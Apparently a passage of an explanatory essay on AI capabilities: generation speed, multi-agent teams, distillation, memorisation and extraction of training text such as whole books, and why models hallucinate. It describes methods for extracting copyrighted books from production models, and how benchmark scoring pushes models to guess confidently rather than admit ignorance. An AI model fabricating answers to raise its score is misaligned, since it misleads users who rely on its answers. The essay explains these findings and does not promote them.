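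A model can't write in parallel the way it reads, because each new token depends on the one before it and needs a separate pass through the network. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measured 54 tokens per second for Astra in September 2026 and listed 45 in a later table. At 50 tokens per second, writing a book of 133,000 tokens would take 44 minutes, about 600 times as long as reading it. That is still about 2,250 words a minute, nine times as fast as a person reads.

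### What takes the time back

Reasoning models take longer to answer because they first write a lot of text that the user never sees. With little reasoning, Astra begins its answer after about 2.5 seconds. At the highest setting, it takes 214 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per task at that setting on the firm's main set of test tasks, while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000. At 50 tokens a second, that would take Astra 9 minutes and Claude Fable 5.1 26 minutes. OpenAI also sells a fast mode with up to twice the speed at twice the price.

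Tools add more waiting. A model operating ordinary office software has to wait for each click to take effect before it can look at the screen and decide on the next one. In simulations reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model took about 40 minutes per computer task, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Physical equipment sets a harder limit. If a biology project takes 10 days of thinking and 30 days of growing cells, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the total from 40 days to just over 30, and thinking even faster would save little more time. AI research has a similar bottleneck because experiments need computing power. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while each researcher ran only about 60% more experiments.

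### Fast reading and slow reactions

GPT-5 reads quickly but can be slow to react, and it scored 3 out of 10 for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give a point for each test in which the AI is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. GPT-5 got no points for spotting a symbol in a page of symbols, reacting to a flash, or saying which of two numbers is larger. Any time it spent "thinking" counted against it.

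Reading speed depends on *throughput*, the amount of text a system processes per second, whereas a reaction test measures *latency*, the delay before it starts to respond. The constant in Epoch AI's formula suggests that Astra would take about 1.5 seconds to respond even to a very short prompt, and Sonnet 5 about 0.5 seconds. A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on. Part of a model's delay comes from the network and from queues at the data centre, so it isn't a limit on computers in general, some of which, such as airbag controllers, react in milliseconds.

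### Learning the book

After 4.4 seconds the book is in Astra's context window, but the model's weights have not changed. Getting new information into the weights takes months, whereas a person who reads the news every morning stays up to date. Astra's training data ends on April 30, 2026, and OpenAI released the model on September 3, so at release it had to look up anything that had happened in the previous four months.

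The comparison reverses for large amounts of material. A person reading day and night would need about 570,000 years to read the 100 trillion tokens that a frontier model might train on. A single copy of Astra, reading one book after another at 4.4 seconds each, would need about 105 years, not counting the extra work of adjusting weights. Developers shorten this time by giving many groups of chips the same weights and different pieces of text. The groups pool their calculated changes, update the weights, and go on to the next batch. The updates have to happen in order because each one starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

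An AI can cover far more subjects than any student, in less time than one degree takes, even though it learns much less from each page. A person is usually quicker to learn a single new fact or a firm's new filing system.

### Copying the weights

A trained model is a file, so anyone who has it and enough chips can start another instance with all the skills of the first. Bostrom points out, in the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, that a human child begins with none of what its parents learned.

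Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases, so that each has whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Present systems can't do this. A skill stored in the weights is available to every instance at once, but what one instance learns in its context window stays there. Other instances get it only if somebody passes on notes or retrains the weights, which could make the model forget some of what it had learned before.

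OpenAI used both routes in September 2026, when its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. When a better-trained version of the model became available during the work, OpenAI moved its running agents to it, which was copying in Bostrom's sense. The agents' discoveries spread more slowly. OpenAI had its coding tool, Codex, collect the most useful insights from each group, and put them into the prompts of other groups, including the one that later found the proof.

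Notes lose detail. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) describes a common arrangement in coding tools, in which a main agent gives work to subagents that have their own context windows and return only summaries. If a subagent tries four approaches and reports only the one that worked, the main agent may never learn why the other three failed.

### Distillation

Weights can be copied only into a network with the same design. To pass a skill to a different model, usually a smaller one, developers use *distillation*, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher". In the simplest form, the teacher generates answers to many questions and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary text. For instance, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training a version of Meta's Llama on the written reasoning of its own R1 model.

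If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn more from each token. The penalty then compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token $v$:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(v)$$

When trained on ordinary text, the student model learns only that the next word in the earlier sentence about the capital of Peru was "Lima". If a teacher model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.90, "Cusco" 0.06 and "banana" almost zero, the student also learns that "Cusco" is a much more sensible mistake than "banana".

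Distillation takes much less computation than repeating the teacher's full training, but the student must still be trained. It learns only what the chosen outputs show, including the teacher's errors, and a small network may not have the capacity to learn all of it. A developer can also use distillation to move notes into a model's weights. The teacher is the model with the notes in its context window, and the student is the same model without them. This would bring current systems closer to Bostrom's synchronised copies if the new training didn't damage old skills.

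### What more agents add

Running many copies at once helps most when a job splits into parts that don't depend on each other. OpenAI and two partners studied mouse brain cells by having thousands of agents each examine the effects of disrupting one gene. The agents finished in 32 minutes, and the researchers estimated that the same review by hand would take months to a year. Experts who didn't know which system wrote each report preferred the agents' joint work to a single agent's 75% of the time, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. Laboratories still have to test the leads in the reports, which will take longer than the agents' review did.

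Copies also help when a problem is hard to solve but a solution is easy to check. If one attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. But copies of one model are not independent, because they tend to have the same blind spots. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is $\rho$, averaging the answers of $N$ copies is worth only as much as averaging

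$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With $\rho = 0.2$, 100 copies are worth fewer than five, and no number of copies is worth more than five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial whether a team has a ceiling of this kind.

Agents that communicate with each other can do better than agents that work separately. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared the best of 100 separate agents with the best of ten teams of ten on 12 tasks. The teams scored 27% higher on average. On one task, putting a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, the teams scored 54.8 out of 100 and the separate agents scored 19.0. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it, and on two of them it also scored lower than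 the 100 separate agents. The small teams probably did better because they could divide the work while still exploring ten different approaches.

Anthropic found a similar pattern when it had 1 to 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 work on tasks lasting up to 24 hours. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that most of the improvement came from going from 1 agent to 10. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time.

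### Where coordination eats the gain

*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that agents talk widely at the start and then keep in touch with about two to five others. If every pair kept exchanging messages, a large team would do little else, because ten agents have 45 possible pairs and 100 agents have 4,950. Requiring teams of eight to use shared files cut the text they wrote by about 42% on work that needed many messages, but only added overhead on work that passed from one agent to the next in a chain.

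Larger teams of agents can also create unnecessary work. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents that had three hours to build a settlement. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

How much a team gains from extra agents depends on what those agents do. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), two agents helping with planning improved results by 3.2% over a single agent, and sixteen improved them by 7.1%. Adding agents to write or check code stopped improving results after the fourth.

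Several studies give reason to doubt that the teamwork matters at all, because a team usually gets more computing power than the single agent it beats. A Stanford study held computing power equal on reasoning problems and found that one agent did as well or better in almost every case, according to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the input text. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the computing power of a single agent only matched it, with both succeeding at 73.9% of tasks.

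These results may not carry over to the newest models. The Stanford study used models from 2025 or earlier, and Noam Brown, who works on agent teams at OpenAI, says that earlier reasoning models were trained to work alone and that messages disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models together with other agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites a comparison of 260 configurations in which stronger models gained less from coordination, but a stronger model gained more on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. A team setup raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 84.3% to 88.5% and the stronger Mythos 5's from 88.0% to 93.3%, according to R&D World (2026). That removed 27% of the weaker model's errors and 44% of the stronger one's.

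### Speed or ability?

*Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, by noze, reports that about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens. One instance writing 50 tokens a second would need more than 80 years to write that much. The proof may not have needed 10,000 agents, though. OpenAI never tried using just one, and Brown told Dwarkesh Patel that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. Brown gave less than 10% of the credit to teamwork and the rest to the strength of the model.

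Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that the output of a team of $N$ GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows as $N^{\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7. A hundred agents would then get 10 to 25 times as much done per hour as one, at 100 times the cost per hour. Naam is more pessimistic about hard problems. He thinks the experiments suggest that each tenfold increase in agents adds at most a fixed gain, and often a smaller one each time. Both can be right, because Ord's figure is about how soon a team finishes and Naam's is about how difficult a problem it can solve. The main evidence against Naam's view is a September paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, which includes a task that a team completed and a single agent never did, even with plenty of time.

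Ord's range is also close to what economists find for human teams, so agents don't yet seem to cooperate better than people do. Their advantage is that they can be recruited faster. OpenAI began its effort on September 1 and had the proof on September 5, and no university could find and brief 10,000 mathematicians in that time.

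## Word-for-word memory of training text

The claim that an AGI would never forget anything is easiest to test on exact wording. If developers have published a model's training text, a researcher can give the model the start of a passage from it and compare the model's continuation with the original. Language models sometimes reproduce whole pages in such tests, although the training program has no step that stores text.

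### How a passage gets into the weights

Each time a passage appears in training, the program makes every token in it slightly more probable, given the tokens before it. The probability that the model will write the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(\text{passage}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5, it has about one chance in a quadrillion of writing the whole passage. At 0.9 per token the chance is 0.5%, and at 0.99 it is 61%. A fairly small increase in each token's probability can therefore make the model likely to write a passage it would otherwise almost never write. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes memorisation in these terms, as the model giving unusually high probability to particular sequences from its training text.

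In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed this process in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They chose 32 memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training text, 32 rarer memorised passages, and two control groups of passages that the models hadn't memorised. They then simulated training steps on the saved copies and calculated how much each piece of text in a step raised or lowered the penalty on each passage.

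In the billion-parameter version, the penalty on the memorised passages began to fall below that on the controls within the first 1% of training. A step on a memorised passage also moved the weights more directly towards predicting that passage than a step on a control passage did. For the frequently repeated passages, the rest of the training text pushed the weights the other way, so the model partly forgot each passage between occurrences and relearned it with repetition. Other text interfered little, on average, with the rarer memorised passages, which may be why the model needed only a few occurrences to memorise them.

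### Testing for memorisation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides the usual test. A piece of text is *extractable* if the model, always choosing the most probable next token, produces it exactly when given the words that precede it in the training data. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

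A short match between a model's output and its training text is weak evidence of memorization, because a good model can predict common phrases. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). The prompt also mustn't contain the matched text. If a user types the first line of *Harry Potter* and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot only copies the line from its context window.

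Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much the length of the text to be reproduced matters. They tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. When the model had to supply only 10 tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages exactly right. Results on the later passages suggested it would have got 1.84% right without having seen them, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been guesswork. With 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the later passages, and that one turned out to contain text the model had seen.

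The exact-match test also misses a lot of memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B failed the test on one passage because its most probable continuation differed slightly from the book, but it had a 14% chance of writing the exact words. Three nearly identical versions of the passage had a combined 36% chance. In the same paper, OLMo 2 32B had at least a one-in-1,000 chance of exactly reproducing any given passage in 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages, or 2.57% if small differences were allowed.

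### Repetition, size and the length of the prompt

Carlini's team tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on their own training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They deliberately included many passages that the collection repeats, up to about 900 times. Three things made a passage more likely to be extractable:

- **Repetition.** The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, and the share they reproduced rose steadily with the number of copies.
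- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of passages that a model reproduced.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450 tokens.

The percentages are high because repeated passages were chosen for the test. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the largest model memorised at least 1% of the training data as a whole.

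Larger models could have scored better only because they predict all text better. To check, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

Newer studies support these findings. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that repetition is still one of the clearest predictors of memorisation. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that an OLMo 3 model with 7 billion parameters memorised up to 50% less code than a 32-billion-parameter version trained on identical data. This study counts code as memorised only if a separate reference model fails to produce it, which excludes code that any good model could guess.

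A failed test doesn't prove that the text is missing from the weights, because the model may reproduce it when given a longer prompt. Similarly, a person may have to sing a song from the beginning to remember the third verse.

### Whole books, and books that left almost no trace

Averages hide very large differences between texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They picked half the books at random and the rest by hand, including many popular titles and books by authors who had sued Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

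The team moved through each book about ten characters at a time. At every position, it gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. The table shows how much of two books lies in passages that a model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%, or at least 50%.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | At least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | At least 50% |
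|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the entire 304-page book. But it could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from Books3, and less than 2% of most of the 200 books, even when the team counted every passage the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing.

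Some books fell in between. By the same 0.1% standard, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist* and 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. With prompts of 800 tokens instead of 50, the figure for *Beloved* rose to nearly 80%.

Fame probably matters because people quote and copy famous books online. The seven largest models in the study, from several companies, had memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain widely quoted lines. But fame doesn't explain why two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, could reproduce only about 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*. Developers' choices also matter, such as how thoroughly they remove duplicates from the training text.

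As a check, the team tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. The models reproduced only copyright notices and popular quotations, which were probably in their training data from other sources.

A model can also hold a trace of a passage that is too weak for it to reproduce the passage in practice. In their 2026 work on definitions, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer novel by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B couldn't have seen. The model gave passages making up 68.5% of the older book a higher probability than any comparable passage in the new one, indicating that they had left a detectable trace in its weights. Some of these probabilities were as low as $10^{-21}$. At a thousand attempts per second, the model would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be likely to write such a passage once. Only 12.3%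 of the book consisted of passages that the model would almost certainly reproduce exactly within 100,000 attempts.

### Commercial models and ordinary use

In late summer 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

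Most runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the team had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. The team recovered nothing from a novel published too recently for any of the models to have seen it. The settings differed between models, so the figures don't show which model has memorised the most. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and its weights may hold much more of the book.

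*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that some commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of certain books after further training. Cooper objects, however, that this measure counts matches as short as five words.

All these studies tried to extract as much training text from the models as possible. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, studied what models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. They gave three open models everyday sentences and searched the full training data for every stretch of text in the replies. The longest match averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 when the prompt was the beginning of a training document. At most 0.03% of the replies to everyday sentences were exact copies of 50 tokens or more.

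The models often copied as much training text when given no prompt, or a single common word, as when given the beginning of a training document. Most of what they copied was software licences, code and templates, which occur many times in the training data.

### How much the weights can hold

Even perfect training couldn't make a model store everything, because a finite set of weights has a finite capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training small models on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no grammar or facts, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

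Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. It takes 11 bits to specify one of 2,048 possibilities, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. If a trained model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, someone who has the model needs only $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to specify that token. At a probability of one half that is 1 bit, and near certainty it is almost nothing. The amount that the model has stored is the difference, added up over all $N$ sequences:

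$$\text{bits stored} = 704\,N - \sum_{\text{tokens}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

The team repeated the training with larger and larger datasets. Each model stored everything at first, but the total amount it stored eventually stopped rising as the datasets grew. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of digits in each weight raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the models made little use of the extra precision.

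A model with a trillion parameters would then hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens of about four characters each, and good compression reduces English to about one bit per character, the text contains 60 trillion bits, or 7.5 terabytes. That is nearly 17 times the model's capacity. A model the size of Llama 3.1 70B can hold about 32 gigabytes, or 0.4% of the same text. The weights also have to hold everything else the model has learned, so the share of the text they can store word for word must be smaller.

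The estimate of 450 gigabytes is a large extrapolation, because the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained on random sequences had 20 million parameters, a 50,000th of a trillion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier, lower estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts. A similar test with random data in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits for another family of small transformers. At those rates, a trillion parameters would hold 250 or 100 gigabytes, and the shortage of space would be worse.

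Training therefore has to select what the model memorises, but the model has room for any particular book. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or 34 kilobytes at one bit each, which is about a millionth of the capacity of Llama 3.1 70B. To be memorised, a book has to be repeated often enough in training that the changes other text makes to the weights don't erase it. When Morris's team trained models on real text without duplicates, the models memorised most passages of a small dataset. With larger datasets, they increasingly learned general patterns instead, until they could complete passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen.

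Not memorizing a text word for word is partly an advantage, because space that a model uses for the exact wording of one page isn't available for patterns that help it with millions of other pages. The weights can also hold the content of a text without its wording, so a model may fail to reproduce an encyclopedia entry and still answer questions about it.

### Comparison with human memory

People forget exact wording quickly, but they can recognise thousands of pictures. In an experiment the psychologist Lionel Standing published in 1973, people looked at 10,000 pictures and later saw pairs, one old and one new. They picked the old one 83% of the time, according to *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images*. Guessing alone would have been right half the time, so 83% suggests that they remembered about two-thirds of the pictures, or roughly 6,600.

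The two pictures in each pair were quite different, so a short mental note such as "a dog on a beach" might have been enough to tell them apart. In 2008, Timothy Brady and colleagues made the choice harder. After people had seen 2,500 objects, they had to tell each one from another object of the same kind, or from the same object in a different state. They were right nearly nine times out of ten. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* cites this work as evidence that adults' visual memory is large and detailed. According to the review *Keeping it real*, tests in which people retrieve their memories in other ways suggest a smaller capacity, but the memories that remain are still detailed.

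None of this is easy to convert into bits. A choice between two pictures can provide at most one bit of information about each picture, however much the brain has stored. The usual figure for human long-term memory, the billion bits that Bostrom cites, comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer. In 1986 he estimated how fast people take in information that they can later use, allowed for forgetting, and added it up over a lifetime. A billion bits is 125 megabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would have 3,600 times that capacity.

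Estimating the brain's capacity from its synapses gives the opposite result. If each of its 100 trillion synapses held 3.6 bits, as each of a model's parameters seems to, the brain could hold 45 terabytes, 100 times as much as the model. Nobody knows whether a synapse stores close to that much. The two estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 360,000 because Landauer counted what people can show they remember, while the synapse estimate is based on what the brain might hold. Morris's method can't show which estimate is right, because no one can read off the probabilities a person gives to every possible next word.

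Human and model memory for exact wording can be compared without measuring it in bits. Some people learn the whole Quran by heart, which usually takes years of daily recitation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce four books almost completely, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorised several, though nobody set out to teach them the wording. Such models have memorised more text than almost any person, but they can't reproduce most of their training text.

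## Recalling facts, and inventing them

Most people who ask a language model a question want a fact and don't care how the training text worded it. The answer may be correct, or it may be false but worded just as confidently. Researchers call such false answers hallucinations or fabrications.

### How a fact comes out of the weights

When a model reads "The capital of Peru is", attention first combines information from the different words. Each layer then passes the result at each position through a second component, the feed-forward network, which multiplies it by large tables of weights. On one common account, such a table $W$ works as a loose kind of memory. The list of numbers that represents "Peru" acts as a key $k$, and the multiplication returns a value:

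$$v = Wk$$

The value holds associations with Peru, such as Lima, the Andes and Spanish. Later layers extract the association that fits "capital", which makes "Lima" the most probable next token.

The key depends on the wording of the prompt. Training text mentions Peru's capital in thousands of different ways, so almost any sensible question produces a key that works. If a fact about a small village occurs in only one sentence, a question worded differently from that sentence may produce a key that isn't similar enough. The model then answers wrongly, although it would have answered correctly if the question had been worded another way.

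### The reversal curse

In the best-known case of this, a model that learns "A is B" from its training text often can't answer a question that requires "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023).

The researchers tested this with invented celebrities. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that GPT-4 generated names and descriptions, which the researchers paired at random so that the pairs could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They then trained models on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". The models learned to name the composer when given the title, but not to give the title when asked about Uriah Hawthorne.

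*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes at least part of this to the training method. In the example, the name comes after the title, so the penalty for failing to predict the name strengthens the link from title to name. No training step penalises the model for failing to predict the title from the name. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found that BERT, an older model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, doesn't have the problem.

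*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) gives another explanation, which is that sentences in ordinary language are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point if the two illnesses are swapped. Training on such text gives a model little evidence that "is" works in both directions. This may explain why models don't learn a general rule of reversal, but the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne is reversible, and a person who understood it could answer both questions.

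These studies date from 2023 to 2025, so they don't measure how strong the reversal curse is in the models of late 2026. Most of those models still learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, so the cause remains. The curse probably shows up less often, because text about famous people and places states most facts in both orders, and developers can add reversed sentences for other facts. A reasoning model can also list composers it knows and check what each one wrote. The curse most likely persists for obscure facts that the training text always gives in the same order. It doesn't apply in the same way to a sentence in the context window, where attention can link the name to the title directly.

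### Correcting one fact can disturb others

Facts change, and some of what a model learned was wrong to begin with. *Knowledge editing* alters a few weights directly, without a new round of training. Suppose Peru moved its capital to Cusco. An editor would want the key for Peru to return a new value $v_{\text{new}}$ instead of $v_{\text{old}}$, and the smallest change to the table that achieves this is

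$$W' = W + \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,k^{\top}}{k\cdot k}$$

For any other key $k'$, the edited table returns

$$W'k' = Wk' + \frac{k\cdot k'}{k\cdot k}\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. If it is 0.2 for Ecuador, a fifth of the correction from Lima to Cusco also gets added to what the model retrieves about Ecuador. The model will probably still answer "Quito", but after thousands of edits the errors can add up to wrong answers about countries whose facts nobody meant to change.

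Editing one fact would leave another unchanged if the two facts' keys were perpendicular, since the fraction would then be zero. But if each key is a list of 10,000 numbers, at most 10,000 keys can all be perpendicular to one another, far fewer than the number of facts a large model holds. Editing methods can protect the most important keys, but not all of them.

An edit can also change too little. If Peru really moved its capital to Cusco, the president's office and the foreign embassies would probably move there too. The edit only changes what the model retrieves for one key, so the model may name Cusco as the capital and still place the embassies in Lima.

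### Why pretraining leads to invented facts

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation begins with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is true. A test of this could use true statements from the training text for one half and plausible false ones for the other, chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It counts as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible false statements.

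Suppose the model accepts a share $s$ of the false statements. Each has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they take up more than $s$ of the model's output. Suppose it also rejects a share $r$ of the true statements, weighted by how often they occur in the text. A model that imitates the text well will then put about $r$ of its output into low-probability statements, and nearly all of these will be false if there are many more false statements than true ones. The model therefore produces false statements at a rate of at least about $s + r$. Its error rate on the test is the average of the two, $(s+r)/2$, so

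$$\text{rate of false output} \;\gtrsim\; 2 \times \text{error rate on the true-or-false test}$$

A model that misjudges 10% of the statements will therefore write false ones at least about 20% of the time. The full formula subtracts two terms from this figure. The first is the ratio of true to false statements, which is 1 to 364 for birthdays. The second is a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text, which pretraining keeps small.

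Models do well on this test when the statements follow a pattern, as in spelling. Birthdays don't follow a pattern, so a model that wasn't trained on a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the others.

The number of facts that occur only once in the training text can be used to estimate how often a model will invent facts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 birthday statements in the text are about people whose birthday comes up only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people not mentioned in the first 1,000. A model that imitates the source will also give birthdays for unfamiliar people about 20% of the time, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala derived this limit in 2024, and the 2025 paper extends it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

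### Why later training doesn't remove them

After pretraining, developers could train a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model reliably answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and about 64 if it guesses.

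They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. A wrong answer could cost $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a level of confidence that the test states in advance. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

for answering. This is above zero only if $p > t$, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.5$ a mistake costs 1 point, at $0.75$ it costs 3, and at $0.9$ it costs 9. With no penalty, $t$ is zero, and even a wild guess is worth making. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would cut the guessing model's score from 64 to 28, while the model that declined would keep its 60.

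### Objections to this explanation

*Innovation* (2026) objects that the 2024 framework has no concept of truth. In that framework, a fact is anything that the source of the training text contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version separates true statements from false ones but assumes that the training text contains only true ones. Its authors expect the errors in real text to increase hallucination, so the result is a minimum.

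The mathematics also applies only to models that closely imitate their training text, so it doesn't show that fabrication is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always says "I don't know" never makes anything up. Their explanation for why fabrication persists through later training is therefore the argument about scoring, which is harder to test because outsiders can't see what developers reward.

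There is some indirect evidence that training for right answers also encourages guessing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measured how often models declined questions that they should have declined. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, were among the three most accurate, with about 80% correct, but declined only 46% and 43% of such questions. Llama 3.3 70B was almost as accurate, at 78%, and declined 66%. However, OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, matched Llama at declining while getting 80% correct.

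Better scoring might also miss some fabrications. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist, examined 64 answers in which the models had declined, and found that 11 still contained false information about related subjects. A test that only records whether a model declined would count all 64 as successes.

### What late-2026 models can recall

OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, set the pattern for tests of factual recall, with short questions that have a single right answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them so that only an expert in the field should know the answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models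 have no web access and are told to decline to answer unless they are confident.

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is Kalai's rule with $t = 0.5$. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. This rate is easy to misread. Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91%, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that this didn't mean 91% of its answers were false.

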